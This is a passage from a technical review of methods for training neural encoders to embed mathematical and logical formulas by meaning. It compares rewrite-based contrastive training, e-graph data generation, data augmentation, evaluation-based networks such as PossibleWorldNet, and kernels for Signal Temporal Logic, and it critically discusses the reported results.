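Gangwar and Kani also wanted an encoder for a wider range of mathematics, including trigonometric functions and logarithms. They used SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to expand, factor and otherwise rewrite expressions in one variable. This gave them 4.7 million ordered pairs from 2.7 million expressions. SemEmb produced a correct equivalent on its first attempt for 72% of the test expressions, and at least one of its 50 candidate answers was correct for 84%. StructEmb reproduced its input more than 99.9% of the time.

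With so few equivalents, most of an expression's five nearest neighbours must be non-equivalent, so the nearest-neighbour score is not useful. Gangwar and Kani instead checked whether the neighbours were similar, defining similarity by operators. By this definition, sin(x + 1) is closer to sin(x) than to log(x). For 4x²·cos(3x − 1), StructEmb's nearest neighbour is 4x²·e^(−3x−1), which has nearly the same constants, and SemEmb's is −10x²·cos(x − 10), which has the same functions.

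Gangwar and Kani also counted how many edits turn the syntax tree of an expression into that of the nearest neighbour each encoder finds for it. Over 2,000 expressions, StructEmb's neighbour needed fewer edits in 1,044 cases and SemEmb's in 261. When they ignored added and multiplied constants, SemEmb's neighbour was closer in 683 cases and StructEmb's in 402. SemEmb thus seems to keep more information about operators and less about constants. Both are part of surface form, so the comparison doesn't show how well either encoder captures equivalence. Gangwar and Kani acknowledge that the edit count does not measure meaning.

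Their analogies are a better test. Adding and subtracting embeddings should solve problems such as "sin(−x) is to −sin(x) as what is to cos(x)?" The correct answer is cos(−x), and copying the minus sign gives a wrong answer. SemEmb solved 9 of 12 analogies based on identities, and StructEmb solved 3.

### Storing rewrites in an e-graph

SymPy's functions return a simplified or expanded result without the intermediate forms. For *E-Gen*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues generated many more rewrites with an e-graph, a data structure that stores equivalent expressions without writing each one out.

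In an ordinary syntax tree, an operator points to particular subexpressions. In an e-graph, it points to e-classes, which are sets of alternatives known to be equivalent. For example, if the operands of + and · can be swapped, the e-graph for (a + b)·(c + d) has one e-class containing a + b and b + a, a second containing c + d and d + c, and a third containing the product of the first two in either order. Together with the four variables, that makes ten entries, which represent 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 expressions. The saving is small here but grows quickly with the size of the expression. A tree with eight different variables and seven such operators has 2⁷ = 128 versions, but the e-graph needs only 22 entries.

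Rules can also merge boxes. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with (x + 8) − 8:

1. The rule (x + y) − z → x + (y − z) adds x + (8 − 8) to the box of the whole expression.
2. The rule x − x → 0 adds 0 to the box of 8 − 8.
3. The rule x + 0 → x merges the box of the whole expression with the box of x.

After the last step, the box that contains x also contains "this box plus 8, minus 8". We can therefore replace x with (x + 8) − 8 any number of times, so the e-graph represents infinitely many expressions. The researchers set limits of 25 tokens per expression and 600 seconds per starting expression.

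They applied about 800 rules to about 5,000 starting expressions and obtained 102 equivalents per class on average. Not every pair is strictly equivalent. They list (−2 + (−1)x/6)⁹ + 3x as a rewrite of (x/6 + 2)⁹ + 3x, but at x = 0 the first is −512 and the second is 512. This may be a misprint. Other rewrites hold only for some values. For example, replacing x with 1/csc(sin⁻¹(x)) works over the real numbers only when x is nonzero and between −1 and 1.

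### InfoNCE and the choice of negatives

Zheng and colleagues trained one transformer to generate equivalents, as Gangwar and Kani had done, and two with a contrastive loss. The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE. For an expression with embedding z and a rewritten version with embedding z⁺, it is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σₖ exp(cos(z, zₖ)/τ)) ],

where the zₖ are the embeddings of the negatives, which are expressions that training treats as non-equivalent. The fraction is the partner's share of the total, and the loss falls as this share rises. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives closest to z.

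Suppose an encoder relies on form and gives a ⇒ b a similarity of 0.6 to its equivalent ¬a ∨ b, 0.9 to b ⇒ a and 0.1 to c ∧ d. With temperature τ = 0.1 and both non-equivalent formulas as negatives, ¬a ∨ b receives 403/(403 + 8,103 + 3), or about 5%, of the softmax weight, and the loss is 3.05. If b ⇒ a is removed from the negatives, the share rises to 99% and the loss falls to 0.007. The encoder is equally wrong in both cases, but in the second the loss is so small that training barely corrects it.

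*E-Gen* uses a variant of this loss that replaces the cosine with the dot product and uses one negative at a time, drawn at random from another class. If ten of the 5,000 classes contained close look-alikes of an expression, about one negative in 500 would come from those classes. A model trained on such negatives should therefore group equivalent expressions well but have trouble telling look-alikes apart.

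The results fit this prediction. In the look-alike test, each of 1,000 expressions comes with seven candidates, only one of which is equivalent to it. For d/dx 2x + sin(x − 4)/6, the right answer is 2 + cos(x − 4)/6. Three wrong candidates, such as d/dx 3x + sin(x − 4)/6, resemble the original expression, and the other three, such as 2 + cos(x/4)/6, resemble the answer. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

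| Test | SemEmb | Generation on E-Gen data | Contrastive, average pooling | Contrastive, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping into 279 classes | 37.7 | 96.7 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Equivalents among 5 nearest | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Equivalents among 20 nearest | 45.6 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Picking the equivalent among look-alikes | 28.6 | 76.4 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| Analogies | 54.9 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 50.3 |
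| Finding mistakes in derivations (F1) | 53.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 77.1 |

In the first three rows, the contrastive networks and the one trained to generate score about the same. Among look-alikes, the contrastive networks score at least 26 points lower. An encoder can therefore group a test set almost perfectly and still choose wrongly half the time when the alternatives look similar. Generation probably does better because every constant and operator affects the output. A network that confuses 2x with 3x will write a wrong token, which raises the loss whether or not a look-alike is in the same batch. Zheng and colleagues do not report which look-alikes the networks chose. Choosing ones that resemble the original would suggest a syntactic shortcut, while choosing ones that resemble the answer could mean that the encoder captures the right general form but loses details.

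SemEmb and the network in the next column have the same objective, so the gap between them comes mainly from the data. One cannot attribute the whole gap to the greater variety of rewrites, because the E-Gen data also has 34 operators to SemEmb's 24, and SemEmb was not trained on some of them, including d/dx. Zheng and colleagues also drew the test classes at random from their own collection, which favors the networks trained on the rest of it.

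Choosing negatives deliberately would make the contrastive loss more demanding. *MAMUT* (Drechsel, Reusch and Herbold, 2025) describes a program that generates equivalent and false versions of 71 well-known formulas. From (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² it can make the equivalent (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab and the false (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + a², a hard negative with the same variables. The paper also counts (c + d)² = c² + 2cd + d² as equivalent, since renaming the variables does not change the identity's meaning. It has good reason not to define equivalence as having the same truth value under every assignment of the variables. True identities hold for all values, so by that definition the binomial formula would be equivalent to every other identity in the collection.

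### A contrastive loss against extra training data

Data augmentation is a simpler way to use rewrites. It adds the rewritten expressions to the training set with the same target outputs as the originals and leaves the loss unchanged. In *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions*, Fan, Prugel-Bennett and Middleton (2026) compared this with a contrastive loss, using a transformer that reads a differential equation and writes its solution. The equation dy/dx = 3·y + x has the same solutions as dy/dx = x + 3·y, but different solutions from dy/dx = 3·x + y, which contains the same symbols. The researchers made each rewrite by swapping the operands of one + or · in the equation.

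They tried this with two ways of giving the transformer each symbol's position. Ordinary positions number the symbols from left to right. Tree positions record the path from the root, starting with 0 for the root and adding 0 for each step to a left child and 1 for each step to a right child. In 3·y + x, the + has the path 0, the · has 00, and 3 and y have 000 and 001. After the swap, the · has 01, and 3 and y have 010 and 011. The paths have changed, but they still show that 3 and y are children of the same operator.

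The table gives the percentage of equations solved after training on 500,000 equations. The first two columns are for 10,000 test equations from the same source as the training data. The last two are for tree positions on two test sets with a different distribution of lengths.

| Training | Ordinary positions | Tree positions | Tree positions, shifted set 1 | Tree positions, shifted set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
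| Original equations only | 59.4 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| With contrastive loss | 58.4 | 60.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| With rewrites as extra data | 60.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 64.6 |

Fan and colleagues expect random fluctuations of about 0.5 points with a test set of this size, so the contrastive loss's gain of 0.3 points with tree positions is no evidence of a benefit. Its drop of 1.0 point with ordinary positions suggests that it may do harm, and augmentation's gain of 2.0 points with tree positions is probably real. Augmentation doubled the training set to a million examples and, because the number of passes through the data was fixed at 60, doubled the number of updates too. Some of the gain may come from this extra training rather than the swaps, although the researchers chose 60 passes because training had converged by then in preliminary runs. On the shifted test sets, augmentation's lead over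 the contrastive loss shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.4 and 0.3.

The comparison also puts the contrastive loss at a disadvantage, because the researchers set τ to 1 and did not tune it. If a batch contains 256 equations and their 256 rewritten versions, each equation has 510 negatives. Even if its partner had an identical vector and all the negatives were at right angles to it, the partner's share would be e/(e + 510), or 0.5%. With τ = 0.1, it would be 98%. A temperature of 1 also puts relatively little extra weight on look-alikes. A negative with similarity 0.9 carries about 2.5 times the weight of one with similarity 0, compared with about 8,100 times at τ = 0.1. A lower temperature might have given contrastive training a better result.

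Augmentation has an advantage in this task because both versions of an equation have the same solution as their target, much as all members of a class have the same target in EqNet. The contrastive loss only requires the two vectors to be close, which does not necessarily help the decoder find the solution. Fan and colleagues measured how many equations were solved but not the distances between embeddings, so the contrastive loss may have drawn the pairs together without making the equations easier to solve.

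Rewrites can also serve as extra data for language models. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) describes a method that rewrites arithmetic and first-order logic with equivalence rules to give a model more varied examples of reasoning during reinforcement learning. It applies the arithmetic rules to single subexpressions, so the value of the whole expression stays the same.

Contrastive pairs can also match a formula with text. *Syntax Meets Semantics* (Susanti and Schubotz, 2026) paired 2,405 scientific formulas with descriptions from Wikidata, such as a description of Newton's second law for F = m·a. With a standard text encoder, the right description was among the ten closest for 10.0% of formulas before contrastive training and 55.6% after it. An encoder that works on the syntax tree reached 57.4%. "Meaning" here is a description of the subject, and the test does not check whether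 two formulas have the same value. The result shows that contrastive training can connect formulas to something outside their surface form, but it is only indirect evidence about equivalence.

### Sampled rules or equivalence in general

Each rewritten pair consists of two equivalent expressions, generated by a program that applies a limited set of rules. If the only rule is to swap operands, an encoder could give both expressions in every pair the same vector by sorting the operands of each + and · alphabetically. The vectors for x·(y + z) and x·y + x·z could still be far apart, even though these expressions are also equivalent. A contrastive loss might even push them further apart if both expressions occurred in the same batch and training treated them as negatives.

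With more rules, chains of rewrites connect more of the equivalent expressions. An encoder that gave exactly the same vector to both ends of every step would also give the same vector to both ends of every chain. But trained encoders are only approximate, and if each step moves the vector by up to ε, ten steps can move it by up to 10ε. Training on pairs taken from anywhere in an equivalence class, as Gangwar and Kani did with the 2017 datasets, avoids this problem because the two expressions can be many steps apart.

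SemEmb scored 100% on the held-out classes of BOOL8, which shows that what it learned carries over to truth tables it was not trained on. This generalization is limited, because a new class does not require a new rule. Replacing ¬(p ∧ q) with ¬p ∨ ¬q works the same way in every class, and SemEmb was trained on thousands of formulas where this rule applies. On BOOLL5, where rewrites were scarce, SemEmb scored 68.7% on classes seen in training and only 36.0% on new ones.

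Testing an encoder on rewrites from a different program comes closer to testing new rules. SemEmb learned from SymPy's rewrites. When it was tested on those of *E-Gen*, 73.5% of an expression's five nearest neighbours were equivalent to it, but only 45.6% of its 20 nearest were. SemEmb apparently found some equivalent forms and missed others. This would be expected if it had learned only some of the rules, though the unfamiliar operators may also be responsible. In the test of mistakes in derivations, encoders trained on E-Gen's rewrites instead judged steps generated by SymPy, flagging a step if its vector was too far from the previous one. The network trained to generate rewrites found 82% of the mistakes, and 75% of the steps it flagged were mistakes. This is a fair result on another program's derivations, but the training rewrites used 800 rules, so few of SymPy's steps can have been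 entirely new.

It is easier to see which rules a network uses when it proves equivalence, because its output lists them. *Proving Equivalence Between Complex Expressions Using Graph-to-Sequence Neural Models* (2021) reports on networks trained with proofs of at most five steps. A network that generated the whole proof at once solved 14% of problems that needed six steps and none that needed seven or more. One that generated a single step at a time solved 81% at six steps and 24% at ten. Working one step at a time therefore helps a network combine rules into longer proofs than those it was trained on, although the longer proofs used no new rules.

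In *Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules* (2021), a late round of training added 556 new selections of rules to the earlier 18,216. The network also proved equivalences between human-written programs from GitHub. These results show that the network can choose flexibly among known rules, but they don't show that it can infer an unknown one.

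One solution is to make the rule part of the input. In a training task from *LIME* (2021), the network receives the expression a + b − c together with the rule A + B = B + A and has to write b + a − c. A network that learns this task can in principle apply a rule it has never encountered, but it could do so without representing what the symbols mean.

A direct test would leave one rule out of training and use it to make the test pairs. The rule must not follow from the others, or the network could pass by combining those. Distributivity, x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z, does not follow from the rules for reordering and regrouping sums and products, but training pairs made with those rules may not contain the information needed to pass. Reordering and regrouping work the same way for + and ·, so if the two operators also appear in the same way in the training expressions, swapping them throughout leaves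 the data unchanged. The same swap turns distributivity into x + (y·z) = (x + y)·(x + z), which is false in arithmetic. Such pairs therefore don't determine which of the two laws is true, whatever the training method. Evaluating the expressions does, since for x = 2 and y = z = 1, both sides of the first law equal 4, while the sides of the second equal 3 and 9.

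## Experiments with truth values: training on how formulas evaluate

Researchers have used evaluation as a training signal in two main ways. Some build evaluation into the network, while others compute a similarity score from the formulas' values and train a network to reproduce that score.

### Entailment data without surface cues

In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) trained networks to decide whether a formula A entails a formula B, meaning that B is true under every assignment that makes A true. Two formulas are equivalent exactly when each entails the other.

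In randomly sampled pairs, surface form correlates with whether A entails B. A had ∧ at its root in 35% of the pairs where A entailed B but in only 20% of the others, because conjunctions tend to be stronger and stronger formulas entail more. B had ∨ at its root in 34% of the entailments and 16% of the other pairs, because disjunctions tend to be weaker and weaker formulas are entailed by more. B also contained fewer variables that were absent from A when the entailment held, 0.80 on average compared with 1.39. A network could use these differences to beat chance without working out any truth values.

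Evans and colleagues removed most of these cues by building the data from groups of four formulas in which A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. For example, p entails p ∨ q, and ¬p ∧ ¬q entails ¬q, but swapping the two conclusions makes both entailments false. Each formula occurs in one true entailment and one false one, so nothing about A alone or B alone predicts the answer. One cue remains because it depends on both formulas. On average, B has 1.25 variables that do not appear in A in the true entailments and 1.60 in the false ones.

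The researchers also removed test formulas that matched a training formula after renaming the variables. They could also rename variables consistently within each training pair, which doesn't affect entailment. Renaming during training raised the accuracy of the tree-based networks by 7 to 15 points, so without it these networks had relied on particular variable names.

### Evaluating formulas in many worlds

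Their own network, PossibleWorldNet, is a TreeNN that processes each pair of formulas many times. Each time, it uses a different list of random numbers, called a world, in place of an assignment:

1. For each variable, the network multiplies the world by a learned matrix and rescales the result to length 1.
2. It computes the vectors of A and B from these variable vectors, using one linear layer per operator and rescaling to length 1 at each node.
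3. A final layer turns the two vectors into a number between 0 and 1, which should be low only if A is true and B is false in that world.
4. The network multiplies the numbers from all the worlds to get the probability that A entails B.

Because the network multiplies the values from all the worlds, one clear counterexample is enough to reject an entailment. The network accepts an entailment only if the value is very close to 1 in every world. With 256 worlds, a value of 0.99 in each gives a product of only 0.08, while 0.9999 gives 0.97.

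A linear layer is enough here because rescaling acts like a threshold. Let true be a vector v of length 1 and false be −v. The network can compute x ∧ y as x + y − v, which is v if both are true, −v if only one is, and −3v if neither is. Rescaling turns −3v into −v, so the result is always true or false. Similar sums work for ¬, ∨ and ⇒. No such sum works for ⊕, but the dataset doesn't contain that operator.

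The table gives each network's accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50%. Formulas in the easy test set are the same size as those in the training set, with up to ten operators. Those in the hard set have 15 to 20 operators, and those in the big set have up to 20 variables and 30 operators. Those in the massive set have 20 to 26 variables. The last set contains 100 examples based on logic textbooks.

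| Network | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of symbol vectors, then a small network | 57.1 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 56.0 |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| Convolutional encoder | 59.7 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| LSTM encoder | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Two-way LSTM encoder | 65.8 | 58.2 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 78.0 |
| LSTM reading both formulas in one sequence | 61.8 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 61.0 |
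| Two-way LSTM reading both formulas in one sequence | 64.0 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 50.5 | 66.0 |
| TreeNN with EqNet's form of Combine | 72.2 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 85.0 |
| TreeLSTM | 77.8 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 75.0 |
| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 73.4 | 96.0 |

The paper's text gives PossibleWorldNet slightly higher scores on the first two sets, 99.3% and 97.3%, but it is far ahead of the other networks either way. All the networks were trained on the same balanced data, so removing surface cues was not enough to make an ordinary TreeNN compute entailment reliably. The transformer did no better than the network that ignores symbol order, but this reflects the training conditions of 2018 more than the architecture, since SemEmb and later transformers learned much more about what formulas mean.

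Evans and colleagues compared PossibleWorldNet with an untrained method that checks random rows of the truth table and accepts the entailment unless a row refutes it. On the hard set, they estimate that checking 32 rows reveals a counterexample with probability 75.9%, and checking 256 rows does so with probability 97.2%. PossibleWorldNet reached a similar accuracy using at most 256 worlds, and its validation error fell steadily as they added worlds. This fits their suggestion that the network learned to treat the random numbers as truth values. The row check starts with the operators' truth tables, while the network had to learn them from yes-or-no labels.

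PossibleWorldNet produces a separate vector for a formula in each world, so it largely avoids having to pack the formula's meaning into one vector. Joining the vectors from a fixed set of worlds would give something like a learned truth table. Evans and colleagues did not try this, so their scores do not show whether equivalent formulas would be nearest neighbours.

### A regulariser for AND and OR

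Xie, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Embedding Symbolic Knowledge into Deep Networks*, used truth values to train a single vector per formula. Their system, LENSR, embeds assignments in the same space as formulas, writing each assignment as a conjunction. Training pulls a formula towards assignments that make it true and pushes it away from those that make it false. With d for squared distance, the loss should be

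max(0, d(formula, true assignment) − d(formula, false assignment) + 1).

The printed formula has the two distances the wrong way round, which would do the opposite of what the researchers describe.

LENSR first converts each formula to a normal form called d-DNNF. In this form, ¬ applies only to variables, the parts joined by ∧ share no variables, and the parts joined by ∨ cannot be true together. For example, a ⇒ b can become ¬a ∨ (a ∧ b). With these restrictions, one can easily count the assignments that satisfy a formula by multiplying the counts at each ∧ and adding them at each ∨. Counting is very hard for formulas in general, so the conversion must sometimes be very hard, and the result can be exponentially longer than the original. In practice, Xie and colleagues converted a formula with 1,000 variables in under two seconds.

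The regulariser is meant to carry these restrictions over to the vectors. At an ∨ node with child vectors q₁ and q₂, it adds the penalty

‖q₁ + q₂ − 1‖²,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The intention is that exactly one child should be true. At an ∧ node, the penalty grows with the dot product of the children, so it favours children at right angles, to reflect that they share no variables.

Actual truth tables satisfy neither condition. In ¬a ∨ (a ∧ b), the two children have the truth tables 1100 and 0001. Their sum is 1101, the truth table of the whole formula, and it would be 1111 only if the formula were always true. At the ∧ node, the truth tables of a and b are 0011 and 0101, whose dot product is 1. The regulariser therefore captures the normal form only loosely, and experiments are needed to determine whether it helps.

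Xie and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns are for deciding whether an assignment satisfies a formula, at three levels of difficulty. The last column is for predicting the relation between two objects in a photograph with the help of rules, such as that a person can wear glasses only if the glasses are inside the person's outline. In that column, the network is counted as correct if the right relation is among its top five predictions. CNF is a more common normal form, in which ∧ joins a series of ∨ clauses.

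| Normal form | Separate weights per node type | Regulariser | Low | Moderate | High | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | no | no | 90.0 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 85.4 |
| CNF | yes | no | 90.3 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 85.7 |
| d-DNNF | no | no | 89.9 | 82.5 | 70.6 | 85.4 |
| d-DNNF | no | yes | 90.2 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 88.0 |
| d-DNNF | yes | no | 90.3 | 81.3 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | 90.4 | 83.0 | 71.5 | 92.8 |

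At moderate difficulty, switching to d-DNNF adds 11 points without the regulariser. The regulariser and separate weights together add another 0.6 points, well within the standard errors, which exceed one point. The conversion probably helps because it does part of the logical work before the formula reaches the network. In the photograph task, by contrast, d-DNNF alone makes no difference, while the regulariser adds 2.6 points with or without separate weights. The researchers do not say how much those scores vary between runs.

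In the ablation, the regulariser therefore helped somewhat in an application, but very little in the test that depends directly on truth values. Xie and colleagues also did not measure the distance between equivalent formulas. Such formulas can still look different after conversion, because a ∨ b can become either a ∨ (¬a ∧ b) or b ∨ (¬b ∧ a).

### Similarity computed from truth tables

One can also skip training and define the vectors by how formulas evaluate. The mathematical tool for this is a kernel, a similarity score that equals the dot product of two vectors, even if nobody writes the vectors out. Saveri and Bortolussi (2023), in *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae*, use a kernel that codes true as 1 and false as −1, multiplies the values of two formulas row by row, and averages the products. If the formulas agree on a share p of the rows, the kernel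 is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A value of 0.8 thus means that the two formulas agree on 90% of assignments. The researchers write this equation with the Jaccard index, which usually means the number of rows where both formulas are true divided by the number where at least one is. The equation is correct only if the index instead means the share of rows where the formulas agree.

The table compares a ∧ b, whose truth table is 0001, with five other formulas. The fourth column applies the similarity that Casavecchia and colleagues define for modal logic to the four assignments. The last column uses a measure from *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* that compares what two conclusions entail.

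| Compared with a ∧ b | Truth table | Kernel, 2p − 1 | Shared true rows | Shared consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b) | 0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0011 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| a ∨ b | 0111 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| a ∧ ¬b | 0010 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| ¬(a ∧ b) | 1110 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores are highest for the equivalent formula, even though it looks less like a ∧ b than a ∧ ¬b does. The scores differ for formulas that are only partly similar. The measure of shared consequences compares the distinct formulas that each conclusion entails, using only the variables and negated variables that matter to that conclusion. For a ∧ b these are a, b, a ∨ b and a ∧ b, and for a, only a. The two lists share one of four formulas, so the score is 0.25. By the same rule, a and a ∨ b score 0, although a entails a ∨ b and their truth tables agree on three of four rows. The semantic similarity of formulas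 that aren't equivalent therefore depends partly on which measure is chosen.

In modal logic, models take the place of truth-table rows. A model consists of several worlds, links showing which worlds are possible from which others, and a truth value for each variable in each world. "Necessarily a" is true in a world if a is true in every world that world links to. Casavecchia and colleagues count a formula as true in a model if it is true in the model's first world. Their satisfaction matrix has a row for each formula and a column for each randomly selected model. Their program adds formulas and models one at a time and replaces models until no two columns are the same.

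Distinct columns do not guarantee distinct rows. For example, the formulas a ⇒ b and ¬a have identical rows if the only columns are the two ordinary assignments in which b is false. The columns differ because both formulas are true when a is false and false when a is true, but they don't include the case where the formulas differ, which is when a and b are both true. Casavecchia and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't known how often this happens with their models.

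The measure for arguments combines the overlap in consequences with the overlap in premises, counting equivalent premises as the same. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* proves that this measure is a kernel. But a language model extracts the premises and conclusion from the text, and a trained classifier predicts which statements entail each other, so the proof doesn't cover mistakes in those steps. On a classification task with 1,137 arguments, the resulting vectors did better than an OpenAI embedding model with all five classifiers. The lead ranged from 1.2 to 8.9 points of F1, and with about 340 test arguments, a gap near the lower end could be due to chance.

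### Robustness in Signal Temporal Logic

Candussio and colleagues trained a transformer using a kernel as the teacher. Their formulas are written in Signal Temporal Logic, whose basic statements compare a changing quantity, called a signal, with a threshold, as in x ≥ 25. The logic has ¬, ∧ and ∨, plus three temporal operators, each with a time interval. "Always φ" means that φ holds throughout the interval, "eventually φ" means that φ holds at some point in the interval, and "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, means that ψ becomes true at some point in the interval and φ holds until then.

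A signal either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but the logic also defines a number called robustness, which measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates the formula. The robustness of x ≥ 25 is x − 25. Negation changes the sign, ∧ takes the smaller of two values, and ∨ takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

Suppose the temperature is 21, 24 and 26 degrees at three successive moments. "Eventually x ≥ 25" has robustness max(−4, −1, 1) = 1, so the signal satisfies it with one degree to spare. "Always x ≥ 22" has robustness min(−1, 2, 4) = −1, so the signal violates it by one degree. The conjunction of the two has robustness −1.

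To compare two formulas φ and ψ, one computes their robustness on many random signals ξ₁, …, ξₙ, which gives two lists of numbers. Let k′ be the cosine similarity of the lists. The kernel is

k(φ, ψ) = exp(−(1 − k′)/σ²),

where σ² is 0.2 by default. Formulas that always have the same robustness score 1. The exponential makes the score drop quickly after that, to 0.61 for k′ = 0.9 and 0.08 for k′ = 0.5. For k′ = 0 it is below 0.01, and a formula and its negation, with k′ = −1, also score close to zero.

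This kernel is slightly stricter than equivalence. Both "x ≥ 1 or not x ≥ 1" and "x ≥ 5 or not x ≥ 5" are always true, but their robustness is the distance of x from 1 in the first case and from 5 in the second, so their kernel score can be below 1. Many common rewrites, such as replacing φ ∧ ψ with ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), avoid this problem because they leave the robustness the same on every signal.

### Distilling the kernel into an encoder

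Training a network to reproduce the output of another system is called distillation. Here the transformer reads the symbols of a formula, and the dot products of its embeddings should match the kernel. For a batch of B formulas, with Kᵢⱼ for the kernel and Sᵢⱼ for the similarity of two embeddings, the loss is

L = (1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Kᵢⱼ − Sᵢⱼ)²,
wᵢⱼ = min(|Kᵢⱼ − Sᵢⱼ|^γ / mean of |K − S|^γ over the batch, C).

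The weight w focuses training on the pairs with the largest errors, and C limits the influence of any one pair. For example, suppose three pairs have errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and γ = 1. The mean error is 0.2, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The third pair then accounts for 97% of the loss, compared with 89% without weights.

A pair-based contrastive loss treats every pair as matched or unmatched, while this loss gives each pair its own target. If two formulas look alike but have a kernel value of 0.2, the loss penalizes an encoder that gives them a similarity of 0.9. The training set contains many such pairs. Candussio and colleagues made 3.3 million formulas by modifying a smaller collection. About 10% are rewrites meant to preserve meaning, 43% keep the original's structure but change its thresholds or time intervals, and 46% combine both kinds of change.

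One rewrite on their list, from φ to φ U ψ or ψ U φ, does not preserve meaning in general. If φ always holds and ψ never does, φ is true and φ U ψ is false. The list may omit a condition on ψ, since the supposedly equivalent test pairs have an average kernel value of 0.997, which would be unlikely if many of them differed in meaning. A faulty rewrite would do little harm in training because the target comes from the kernel, which would give the altered formula a lower similarity. A contrastive loss that treated the two formulas as a matching pair would train the encoder to represent them as equivalent when they are not.

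### Look-alikes after distillation

To test the encoder for syntactic shortcuts, the researchers looked for hard negatives, pairs of formulas that needed the fewest edits to turn one into the other but had a kernel value below 0.7. In the next table, each cell gives the average embedding similarity followed by the average kernel value. The rows are three ways of pooling: a special summary token, the average, and the ordinary start token.

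| Pooling | Equivalent pairs | Random pairs | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 0.966 / 0.997 | 0.182 / 0.170 | 0.308 / 0.225 |
| Average | 0.954 / 0.997 | 0.201 / 0.163 | 0.332 / 0.221 |
| Start token | 0.946 / 0.997 | 0.171 / 0.152 | 0.280 / 0.182 |

The first row repeats the figures discussed earlier, with an excess over the kernel of 0.083 for look-alikes and 0.012 for random pairs. In all three versions, the excess is between 0.07 and 0.08 larger for look-alikes. Surface form may still have an influence, but look-alikes also have higher kernel values than random pairs, so the encoder might instead be overestimating all pairs in that range. Comparing look-alikes with pairs that have the same kernel value but look different would settle this.

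Candussio and colleagues did not compare their encoder with one trained without the kernel. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer trained this way encodes formulas mostly by meaning, but not how much the kernel contributes. Training on the same 3.3 million formulas with an ordinary contrastive loss and hard negatives might have worked as well.

To test how much information the embeddings hold about a formula's behaviour, the researchers also froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict from each embedding the probability that a random signal satisfies the formula. The predictions had a correlation of 0.947 with the true values, compared with 0.994 for predictions from the kernel. For average robustness, the correlations were 0.910 for predictions from the embeddings and 0.999 for those from the kernel. The encoder thus loses some of the information in the kernel it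 learned from.

### Merging equivalents and recovering the wording

An encoder that gives all equivalent formulas the same vector solves the original problem, but no decoder can then tell which formula produced the vector. If a class has m equally likely members, the best decoder recovers the original formula with probability 1/m. An average class in BOOL8 has 1,111 members, for which this probability is about 0.09%. To allow exact reconstruction, an encoder must give equivalent formulas at least slightly different vectors.

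Saveri and Bortolussi addressed this with two vectors, one from a network that processes the syntax tree and one computed from the truth-table kernel. Their decoder builds a formula from both, and its design rules out most syntax errors. With five variables, the best version with both vectors reproduced the exact syntax tree 87.4% of the time. Accuracy was 93.9% without the kernel vector, so the information about meaning did not help recover the syntax.

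They also kept the kernel vector and replaced the other vector with random values. Formulas decoded from the same kernel vector then had an average kernel similarity of 0.80 to one another, compared with 0.17 for random formulas. By the equation above, a similarity of 0.80 means that two formulas agree on about 90% of assignments, or about 29 of 32 rows. The kernel vector therefore determined most of a formula's meaning, while the wording varied. The method did not scale well beyond five variables.

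For many uses, any formula with the right meaning will do. In *Bridging Logic and Learning*, Candussio, Saveri and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write a temporal-logic formula from a kernel vector, which lists the formula's kernel values with 512 or 1,024 fixed reference formulas. They judged the output by its behaviour rather than its wording. For the median test formula, the robustness values of the best decoder's output and the original had a cosine similarity of 0.985, and the two formulas disagreed about satisfaction on 2.7% of signals. Looking up the nearest vector in a database of millions of formulas gave a similarity of 0.926 and disagreement on 9.1% of signals. For the worst 1% of formulas, however, the decoder's output and the original disagreed on about two thirds of signals or more.

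The decoded formulas were often shorter than the originals. The researchers attribute this to the training set, which contains formulas with similar vectors but very different lengths. Most of them are simple, so the decoder learns a bias toward short ones. This is useful when a person has to read the result. In one application, the researchers searched the vector space for formulas that separate normal from abnormal signals. The best ones had at most three nodes in their syntax trees and made no mistakes on the test data in their best runs. Some vectors the search tried did not correspond to any formula, and the decoder could produce invalid strings for these.

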